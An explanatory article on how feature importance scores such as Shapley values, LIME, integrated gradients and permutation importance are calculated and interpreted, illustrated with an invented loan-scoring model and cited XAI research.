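# Numerical explanations of AI decisions: what feature importance scores and statistical metrics tell users

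## What is a numerical explanation of an AI decision?

A numerical explanation of an AI decision is a number, or a small set of numbers, given with a system's output to help a person understand it. It may be a score for how much each piece of information counted, a ranking of factors, a confidence percentage or an accuracy figure. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and fraud investigators use these numbers. Most of the methods come from a research field called explainable AI, or XAI.

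An invented loan application shows what these numbers look like. A lender uses a model, which here is a fixed rule for turning facts about an applicant into a risk score. Every applicant starts at 10 points. Low income adds 10, high debt adds 20 and a late payment adds 5. If low income and high debt occur together, the model adds a further 30. Let I, D and L equal 1 when an applicant has low income, high debt or a late payment, and 0 when she does not. Then:

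risk score = 10 + 10I + 20D + 5L + 30(I × D)

The lender declines anyone who scores above 40. One applicant has all three problems, so her score is 10 + 10 + 20 + 5 + 30 = 75, and the lender turns her down.

A feature is an input to a model. This model's features are low income, high debt and late payment, while in other systems a feature may be a pixel or a word. The model's output is 75. The lender decides on the refusal in a separate step, by comparing that output with the limit of 40.

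### The numbers an applicant might receive

If she asks for an explanation, the lender could give her any of the following. The confidence and accuracy figures are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Number | In the loan example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | High debt +35, low income +25, late payment +5 | What counted in this case, and how much? |
| Ranking | High debt, low income, late payment | What counted most in this case? |
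| Global importance chart | Late payment 3.0, high debt 2.15, low income 1.65 | What counts in general? |
| Confidence score | 90% | How likely is this particular output to be correct? |
| Accuracy | 85% | How often is the model right? |

An attribution is an importance score for one particular decision. The late payment gets a score of 5, because it added 5 points and affected nothing else. The 30 points for the combination belong to income and debt jointly, so any list with one number per feature has to split them by some rule. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives half to each here. Debt then gets 20 + 15 = 35 and income gets 10 + 15 = 25. With the late payment's 5 and the starting 10, the list adds up to 75. The ranking keeps only the order, so the applicant can no longer see that debt counted seven times as much as the late payment.

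Attributions are local scores, which concern one case. Global scores describe the model over many cases, and the two can rank features differently. Suppose our applicant is one of 100, of whom 60 had a late payment, 10 had high debt and 15 had low income. She is the only one who had both high debt and low income. Averaging everyone's attributions gives the figures in the table, where late payment ranks first because it is so common, although it counted least for her. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a given case, and the reverse.

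The confidence score and the accuracy figure contain no reasons for the decision. The 90% confidence score applies only to her case, and whether nine in ten such predictions come true depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. The 85% accuracy figure is the same for every applicant, approved or declined. The risk score of 75 is a sum of points, though it is easy to mistake for a percentage. The formula does not imply that 75 in 100 applicants like her would fail to repay.

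A classifier can also reach high accuracy for bad reasons. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained one to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. They then computed which words had influenced a single prediction. Among them were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, and they concluded that nobody should trust the classifier or the test.

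The right number depends on what the person wants to know. *Questioning the AI* (2020) made this case from interviews with 20 designers, which produced a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) matched the question bank's nine categories to kinds of explanation. Attributions suit "why this prediction?", global importance suits "how does the model work overall?", and accuracy and confidence both come under performance. Their list also includes "how could I get a different result?", which is probably what a declined applicant most wants to know. None of the numbers in the table gives her that directly. She would need a counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have altered the decision. For example, without the high debt, she would have scored 25 and got the loan.

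### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model produced its output, and plausible to the degree that it seems convincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

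Suppose the lender's letter named the late payment as the main reason for refusal. The letter would be plausible to many people, since a missed payment is an obvious reason to refuse credit, but it would be unfaithful, because without the late payment the applicant would score 70 and the lender would still decline her. A letter that listed 10 points for income, 20 for debt and 5 for the late payment would be better, because each figure comes straight from the formula. But with the starting 10, those figures add up to only 45, and the letter would still omit the largest single item in her score.

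An explanation that is simpler than the model must lose some information, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. Faithfulness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended. They wanted researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish whether it reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not establish it either. They imagined a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon rely on the sensible-looking highlights and do better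 at their task, even though the highlights had no connection with how the system reached its answers.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing about a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the words a system highlights match the words human annotators would pick.

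Anyone can check the lender's letter against the loan formula. Large models offer no such formula, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to assess faithfulness through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The paper raises particular concern about language models because they can produce fluent, persuasive explanations that miss what influenced the output.

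### Numbers that are the model, and numbers about a model

The loan formula resembles a credit scorecard, a table in which each fact about an applicant earns a fixed number of points and the total guides the decision. The points are the model, so a loan officer who reads them sees the whole calculation and needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

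This stops working when the model is, say, a thousand decision trees or a large neural network. There are no points to read off, so someone has to compute importance scores afterwards, often by running the model on altered inputs and recording how the output changes. Researchers call these post hoc explanations. Lundberg and Lee described the result as a second, simpler model that approximates the complex one. Liao and Varshney accept that approximations can be useful but warn that such methods leave out unusual cases and may even misrepresent what the original model computes.

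"High debt: +35" could be an entry on a scorecard, which the lender applies to everyone, or an estimate that holds for one applicant and depends on the method. In the loan example it is an estimate, because the formula contains a 20 for debt and a 30 for debt combined with low income, but no 35. An ordinary scorecard would not have this problem, since each factor has its own points, but a single rule about a combination of factors is enough to make the model differ from a list of scores.

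A model can have a readable form and still be hard to understand. Ribeiro and his co-authors pointed out that a simple weighted sum becomes unreadable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a component of language models. Many researchers had read its weights as a direct display of what the model relied on, until later work cast doubt on that reading. Complex models are also not always worth the loss of readability. Liao and Varshney cite research in which readable models performed about as well as opaque ones, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features, such as the data in a typical loan application.

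### From scorecards to SHAP

Credit scorecards came into use in the mid-twentieth century, well before machine learning was common in lending. Research on explaining AI began separately, with expert systems, which reasoned from rules written by people. Liao and Varshney date the term "explainable AI" to about half a century ago, while Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, trace its origin to the 1980s. Both describe a second wave of interest that came as opaque machine learning models spread.

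Two methods from that second wave now dominate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016. It fits a simple model around one case and reports that model's weights as attributions. It works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME gives the doctor a short list of weighted symptoms: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction.

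In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for a model's features. They discuss three earlier methods that also applied Shapley values to predictions. Their contribution was to show that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature, like the 10 + 35 + 25 + 5 in the loan example. They also proved that Shapley values are the only choice of those numbers that meets three conditions they considered desirable.

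Industry took up SHAP quickly. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that feature importance was the most common kind of explanation in use, with Shapley values its most common version. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explainability method, 72% reported feature importance and 64% Shapley values. The most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and so needs explaining afterwards. AI use has probably grown since. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents to the next survey, published in October 2026, used AI, compared with 75% in 2024,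 although the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed.

### Who receives the numbers

The developers who build and test the model use importance scores mainly to find faults, as Ribeiro and his co-authors did with the newsgroup classifier. In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, machine learning engineers were by far the most common readers of explanations.

Professionals who decide with the system's help include loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts. Bhatt and colleagues list a financial organisation that gave loan officers feature importance scores for a model of loan repayment. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) modelled the test interface in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* on professional risk tools. For each case, it showed the model's score and percentile, a bar chart of Shapley attributions, and reason codes, which are short standard phrases giving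 the grounds for a decision.

In the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, people affected by a decision, such as the loan applicant, seldom saw explanations of this kind. Some companies wanted to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions and expected regulation to require it. But interviewees were reluctant to share importance scores that often disagreed with experts' judgment, partly because models pick up chance patterns in data that have no causal basis. They also said that some explanations took too long to compute and others risked revealing private information.

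It matters which of these groups a study tested. Someone who builds models reads a chart with knowledge that an applicant lacks, and in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) doubt that many non-expert readers know how SHAP arrives at a high or low score. Readers can interpret even a plain accuracy figure differently. Ehsan and colleagues describe an earlier study of a workplace where business analysts used a model's accuracy to judge whether it was good or bad, while data scientists looked for the types of error behind it. The declined applicant has reason to want the data scientists' detail, because 85% accuracy doesn't show how often the model rejects people who would have repaid.

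## How are feature importance scores calculated?

Methods for calculating feature importance scores differ in which of a model's inputs they change, what they replace the original values with, and how they combine the results. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients each produce scores for a single decision, while permutation importance produces scores for a model across many cases.

The loan model has only three yes-or-no features, so a short table can list everything it does.

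| Problems the applicant has | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Late payment | 15 |
| Low income | 20 |
| Low income, late payment | 25 |
| High debt | 30 |
| High debt, late payment | 35 |
| Low income, high debt | 70 |
| All three | 75 |

The declined applicant scores 75. Someone with none of her three problems scores 10 and can serve as the reference, which leaves 65 points to divide among the problems. A different reference would give different importance scores.

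### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method, usually called occlusion, removes each problem in turn and records how far the score falls. Without low income, the applicant would score 35, a fall of 40. Without high debt, she would score 25, a fall of 50, and without the late payment, 70, a fall of 5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces this approach to image classifiers, where researchers covered one patch of an image at a time.

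The three falls add up to 95, which is 30 more than the total to be explained. The model adds 30 points when low income and high debt occur together, and removing either problem removes all 30, so the method counts them twice. Adding each problem on its own to the reference application, which has none of these problems, gives 10, 20 and 5. That totals 35 and leaves out the 30 points for the combination.

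Statisticians call the 30-point term an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on another. It is the only reason the methods below give different importance scores for this applicant. Without it, removal, Shapley values, integrated gradients and a linear fit would all return 10, 20 and 5.

The figure of 40 for income is still correct in a narrower sense, because the applicant's score would fall by exactly 40 if her income rose and nothing else changed. However, 40, 50 and 5 are not shares of a total.

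### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Here the features are the players and the 65 points are the earnings. The method gives the reference applicant the three problems one at a time and credits each problem with the points it adds. A problem's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Low income | High debt | Late payment |
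|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payment | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Income, late payment, debt | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Late payment, income, debt | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Debt, income, late payment | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Debt, late payment, income | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Late payment, debt, income | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| **Average** | **25** | **35** | **5** |

Every row adds up to 65, and so do the averages. The 30 joint points are assigned to whichever of income and debt is added second. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each gets 15 of those points on average.

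The usual formula gets the same result by grouping the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when feature i is added to S.

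Low income adds 10 points when neither of the other problems is present (a third of the orders) or when only the late payment is (a sixth). It adds 40 points when only high debt is present (a sixth) or when both other problems are (a third). The weighted average is 25 points.

### The four axioms

The reason to average over orders is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once. Each axiom excludes a rule that a lender might otherwise have picked.

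| Axiom | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the whole difference from the reference | Removing one feature at a time gives 95 instead of 65 |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every group get the same score | Using a single order gives all 30 joint points to whichever of income and debt comes second |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes the output gets zero | Equal shares would give 16.25 points to an irrelevant fourth feature, such as shoe size |
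| Additivity | If a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of their scores | Shrinking 40, 50 and 5 until they total 65 gives the late payment 3.4 points, although it added 5 and affected nothing else |

Efficiency lets the lender print a list that reconciles with the score. Symmetry keeps the order of database columns from affecting the result, and the dummy axiom keeps irrelevant features off the list. Additivity mostly helps programmers, who can explain each part of a large model separately and add up the explanations.

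The loan formula shows why the axioms allow only one set of scores. Apart from the starting 10, the formula is a sum of four pieces, one for each problem and one for income and debt together. The late payment never affects this last piece, so the dummy axiom gives it zero there. Income and debt play identical parts in the piece, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 30, so each gets 15. Each of the other pieces involves only one feature, which gets all of that piece's points. Adding up the scores from all four pieces, as additivity requires, gives 25, 35 and 5 again. Sarpong and Commey set out the general proof, which works because any table of scores like the first one above can be broken down into pieces of this kind.

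An applicant would probably question the equal split of joint points first. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people recruited online a small decision tree for disease risk and told them that a patient with both fever and a cough had gone from a risk of 20 to a risk of 80. The participants then divided the 60 points between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split. This supports symmetry as a convention people find natural, at least when two features have identical roles.

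Lundberg and Lee used slightly different conditions in their proof. They called efficiency "local accuracy" and added "missingness" and "consistency". Missingness gives an absent feature a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

An older method for decision trees breaks this last condition, as Lundberg and colleagues showed with the fever and cough example. The method considers features in only one order, the order in which the tree tests them. Their first tree tests for fever first and gives a risk of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. The second tests for cough first and adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20 in the first tree and 25 in the second.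 For a patient with both symptoms, the older method gives the cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, even though the cough matters more there. The cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

The axioms do not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey consider this choice often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation. They also mention an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which averages over groups of features instead of the orders in which features are added. In the loan example it happens to give the same scores as the Shapley value (25, 35 and 5), but it does not always satisfy efficiency, so its scores may not add up to the total change in the prediction.

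### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so d features need 2ᵈ evaluations. Three features need 8, as in the first table, 20 need just over a million, and 100 need about 10³⁰. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A single evaluation can take many runs of the model if absent features take a range of typical values instead of one fixed value.

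Most software therefore works from a sample. One method draws some orders at random and averages what each feature adds. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as much computing.

Sampling can change the ranking of features as well as their scores. In the loan example, income earns 10 points in half of the orders and 40 in the other half, so its true score is 25. With nine random orders, the estimate would typically be off by about 5 points. About 9% of the time, income would rank above debt, whose true score is 35, and the applicant would see the wrong main reason. With 100 orders, the typical error falls to 1.5 points and the wrong ranking almost never occurs. Real models have more features, often with closer scores, so a lender that reran a sampled explanation for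 the same person could get the reasons in a different order.

### LIME

LIME asks which simple weighted sum best imitates the model around one case. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues described, the procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as words in a message or patches of an image.
2. Create variants of the case by switching off random selections of parts.
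3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using only a limited number of parts, and report its coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and z is a variant. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), in which D is the distance between the variant and the original case. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

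The loan model has only eight possible variants, so sampling is unnecessary. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives income 25, debt 35 and the late payment 5, the same as their Shapley values. The scores change when variants close to the applicant count for more. With straight-line distance, D² equals the number of problems removed, so LIME's formula multiplies a variant's weight by the same fraction for each problem removed.

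| Weight multiplied, for each problem removed, by | Low income | High debt | Late payment | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all variants count equally) | 25 | 35 | 5 | 67.5 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 71.7 |
| 1/4 | 34 | 44 | 5 | 73.8 |
| 1/9 | 37 | 47 | 5 | 74.7 |
| Almost 0 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 75.0 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, LIME's scores move from the Shapley values towards the results of removing one problem at a time, again because of the interaction. Close to the applicant, nearly every variant that counts still has one of the two interacting problems, so removing the other also removes the 30 joint points. Farther away, many variants already lack one of the two, so removing the other takes away fewer points. The late payment is not part of the interaction, so its score is 5 at every neighbourhood size.

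The last column shows another difference from Shapley values. When all variants count equally, the fitted sum starts from 2.5 instead of 10 and puts the applicant at 67.5, although the model gave her 75. LIME is designed to fit the whole neighbourhood well and does not force the explanation to match the decision being explained. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for this and for using rules of thumb for its closeness weights and penalty. The match between the first row and the Shapley values also depends on the formula. If the 30 points required all three problems together, an equally weighted fit would credit each problem with 7.5 points, while the Shapley rule would credit each with 10.

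Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the parts chosen for the explanation may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", no patch of the image can account for the label. Second, a weighted sum may fit the model badly even close to the case being explained, if the model behaves irregularly there. They suggested measuring the fit on the variants and showing it to users, which would give some warning of a bad fit. In their tests on a laptop, explaining a case with 5,000 variants took under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining a single image took about ten minutes for a large neural network.

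### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's procedure yields exact Shapley values if it drops the penalty and replaces the closeness weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of size |S| that d features can form. They called the result KernelSHAP. The formula gives infinite weight to the variant with every feature present and the one with none. In practice this forces the fit to match the model exactly in those two cases, so the scores have to add up. In the loan example, the fit must give 10 for the reference and 75 for the applicant. The other six combinations get equal weights, and the result is 25, 35 and 5.

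KernelSHAP's weights become very uneven as the number of features grows. With ten features, a combination with only one present, or only one missing, gets 70 times the weight of a combination with five present. LIME steadily reduces the weight as more features are removed, but KernelSHAP gives combinations missing nearly all their features as much weight as those missing almost none.

KernelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. When there are too many combinations of features to run, it fits the sum to a sample of them, and the scores are then estimates. Even this can be too slow for a company that checks payments as they happen. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the Shapley values in one step, within milliseconds, and compared its results with those of a much longer KernelSHAP run. The version that matched best agreed with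 KernelSHAP on the most important feature about 90% of the time, and in the remaining cases the faster method would show the reader a different top reason.

Decision trees allow an exact calculation without exponential computing time. A tree applies a series of tests to a case and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A model may add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. Lundberg and colleagues devised TreeSHAP, which goes down each tree once and tracks what share of all feature combinations, of each size, would reach each branch. Where a test uses a feature that a combination leaves out, one version of the method follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Because of additivity, the program can then sum the scores over all the trees.

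For T trees with up to L leaves and a maximum depth of D questions, the computing time grows in proportion to T × L × D². The time for the direct calculation grows in proportion to T × L × 2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. With trees ten questions deep and 100 features, D² is 100 and 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. This speed makes it practical to calculate exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, for the tree-based models common in finance.

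The same paper offers SHAP interaction values, which show joint points separately by scoring each pair of features as well as each feature alone. For the loan applicant, the scores would be 10 for income, 20 for debt, 5 for the late payment and 30 for income with debt, which matches the lender's formula. The drawback is length, since a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and few readers would look at a chart of that size.

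### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, feature importance can also be calculated from gradients, which software can compute quickly. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If the loan formula also accepted values between 0 and 1, the gradient for income would be 10 + 30D. This is 40 for the declined applicant, whose D is 1, and 10 for the reference applicant, whose D is 0. The 40 equals the fall from removing only low income from the declined application, and the 10 equals the rise from adding only low income to a clean one. A gradient taken at a single point therefore has the same weakness as removing or adding one feature.

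It can also miss a feature entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference x′ to the case x:

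IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α is the fraction of the way travelled. In the loan example, all three problems grow together from 0 to 1, so at fraction α the gradient for income is 10 + 30α. It rises steadily from 10 to 40, so its average is 25. The same calculation gives 35 for debt and 5 for the late payment. The scores always add up to the difference between the case and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to efficiency.

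Shapley values also follow paths from the reference to the case, but they change features one at a time from their reference values to their case values and average each feature's effect over every order. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the loan but can disagree elsewhere. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to the first input because it is always the smaller along the straight line. Shapley values attribute half to each input because neither can raise the output while the other is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

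The practical argument for integrated gradients is speed. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in a single order means running the network 10,000 times. Integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 runs in all. The method requires a model with usable gradients, which excludes decision trees because their outputs change in steps. It also runs the model on inputs that may make no sense, such as an applicant with half a late payment.

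### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of cases with known outcomes, shuffles the feature's values among those cases, and measures how much the error changes. In a loan model, for example, shuffling the debt values keeps the number of applicants with high debt the same but breaks the link between debt and repayment.

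Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the score as a ratio:

importance = error with the feature shuffled / error with the original data

A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy. Values below 1 occur when the model has learned a relationship the wrong way round, so its error is lower with scrambled values than with the real ones. Some analysts report the difference between the two errors instead of the ratio. The idea comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

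If the lender counts each wrong decision as an error, it can calculate permutation importance for late payments across its 100 applicants. Applicants with both low income and high debt score at least 70, and all others score at most 35. A late payment adds 5 points, which can never move anyone across the limit of 40. Shuffling late payments therefore changes no decisions, and their importance is exactly 1, which means no reliance. Yet late payment ranks first in the chart of average attributions, at 3.0, because the chart measures points in the risk score rather than wrong decisions. Permutation importance could give a different result if the lender measured error in points.

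Because the score depends on outcomes over many cases, it does not explain why one applicant was declined. Calculating it also requires outcomes that lenders often lack, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. The score applies to one fixed model. Deleting a column and training a new model measures something different, because the new model can partly replace the missing feature with related ones.

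### How local scores become a global chart

The global chart in SHAP's own software starts from the local scores. For each feature, the program takes the attribution in every case, ignores the sign and calculates the average:

global importance of feature i = (|φᵢ| for case 1 + … + |φᵢ| for case n) / n

Ignoring the sign prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but it also hides whether a feature tends to raise or lower the output.

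Among the 100 loan applicants, 60 had a late payment worth 5 points each, which gives the average of 3.0 in the chart. High debt gave nine people 20 points each and the declined applicant 35, for an average of 2.15. Low income gave 14 people 10 points each, the declined applicant 25 and the other 85 nothing, for an average of 1.65. That average doesn't show that income was a large part of the reason for her refusal. If the lender ranked features by their largest score instead, late payment would drop from first place to last, with 5 points compared with 35 for debt and 25 for income.

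*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in a model trained on US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average score but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average score, 0.43 against 0.73, but were in the top three for 34% of people. Capital losses ranked eighth by average score but second by range (the gap between the highest and lowest scores), because a few people had extreme losses. A developer who looked only at the usual chart of average scores would have had little reason to examine those cases.

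Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the standard chart at some point in their work. Seven of them returned for a second study and saw it beside three alternatives: the range, the range without the most extreme tenth of cases, and how often a feature reached the top three. The extra charts made them less sure that they understood the model. The researchers considered this an improvement because the standard chart had encouraged simple answers. One participant followed up an alternative ranking and noticed patients with recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that pointed to faulty data. Participants also doubted that they would have time for four charts in ordinary work.

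Software for tree models often calculates "feature importance" without attributions or shuffling. It reports either "gain", the total reduction in error from all the questions about a feature, or the number of questions about that feature in the trees. Lundberg and colleagues tested both measures on the fever and cough trees. In the tree where the cough mattered more, average Shapley values and permutation importance ranked it above fever, but gain and question counts did not. Readers of a "feature importance" chart therefore need to know which calculation produced it.

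### When the features are words

With a language model, the features are usually pieces of the prompt, the text that a user types in. The basic procedure is still to remove some of the features, run the model again and compare the results. But unlike the loan model, which returns a number, a language model returns text and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Someone has to turn its answers into a number before any of the formulas can apply.

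*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a yes-or-no test that the user defines, such as whether the answer contains the word "no". For every altered prompt, the tool requests ten answers and records the proportion that pass. It then uses KernelSHAP to calculate how much each piece of text raised or lowered that proportion. If the true proportion is 50%, an estimate from ten answers will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, so small scores may be noise.

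The number of answers the model must generate depends on how many pieces the prompt is divided into. The standard SHAP software, whose sampling method the tool uses, allows up to 2d + 2,048 altered inputs for d features. If each word is a feature, a 100-word prompt could need 2,248 altered prompts and, at ten answers each, 22,480 answers. Dividing the same prompt into six phrases leaves only 64 combinations and 640 answers. For interactive use, Boyle and colleagues reduce the sample to keep the waiting time reasonable, which makes the scores less precise.

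Scores for larger pieces of text may also be more meaningful than scores for single words. Removing "not" from "does not eat raw meat" reverses the meaning, and removing "raw" changes what the person refuses to eat, so neither change shows much about the effect of the whole statement. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked whether a restaurant that served only steak tartare suited a customer who loved steak but would not eat raw meat. It correctly advised against the restaurant. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant ones but did not show which details in them mattered. The user then scored phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately, and these received high scores. A fidelity measure, based on how quickly the answer changes as high-scoring text is removed or restored, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

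Because users can regroup words freely, they can keep dividing the text until the explanation matches what they expected. The fidelity measure is partly meant to guard against this. Four machine learning specialists compared the tool's explanations with those from two automatic methods and judged the human-made groupings most helpful in 64% of cases. This is weak evidence because there were so few judges, and it concerns how helpful the explanations seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

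A yes-or-no test does not suit a prompt that asks for a long answer or a computer program. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) describes an earlier method, TokenSHAP, which removes tokens (words or parts of words) and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. Tokens whose removal changes the answer a lot get high scores. The scores therefore depend on how similarity is measured. A measure based on shared words could rate two programs as almost identical even though a single changed symbol makes one of them fail.

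Vitale and colleagues propose FeatureSHAP, which groups tokens into units a programmer would recognise, such as the task description or a rule about capital letters, and compares answers using a measure suited to the task. To test it, they inserted irrelevant passages into prompts and kept only those that left the model's output unchanged. A sound method should give such passages scores near zero, and FeatureSHAP did so more reliably than random scoring or scoring by a language model. This tests the dummy axiom in practice, but it does not establish that the scores for relevant passages are right.

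These methods only require sending prompts and reading answers, so they work on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Integrated gradients and attention-based methods need access to the network itself.

Text also tends to repeat itself, which has the opposite effect to the interaction in the loan model. If a prompt mentions twice that the customer will not eat raw meat, removing either mention may leave the answer unchanged. Removing one piece at a time would then give both mentions a score of zero, while the Shapley rule would divide the credit between them. A low score for an instruction is ambiguous for a similar reason. Vitale and colleagues point out that the model may have ignored the instruction, in which case the answer could be wrong, or it may have been going to do what the instruction asked anyway.

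## What is a score measured against?

An attribution describes a difference between two cases. "High debt: +35" means that high debt accounts for 35 of the points that separate the loan applicant from another person. So far that person has been someone with none of her three problems and a risk score of 10, but the lender could have chosen a different person. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense until someone specifies what the input should have been instead.

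The applicant's case is compared with a baseline, which may be one reference case or a whole population. The table below keeps the model, the applicant and the Shapley rule the same and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | Starting value | Low income | High debt | Late payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the three problems | 10 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 75 |
| A population in which half have each problem, independently | 35 | 16.25 | 21.25 | 2.5 | 75 |
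| An applicant whose only problem is high debt | 30 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 75 |

The second row averages each score over many reference applicants. Half of the population has low income, and compared with them the applicant's income gets 0 points. It gets 25 compared with the quarter who have neither low income nor high debt, and 40 compared with the quarter who have high debt but not low income. The average is 16.25. All three scores are lower than in the first row because many people in the population share her problems. Scores can also be negative here. An applicant without a late payment would get −2.5 for that feature because she is better placed than the average person, while in the first comparison she would get 0.

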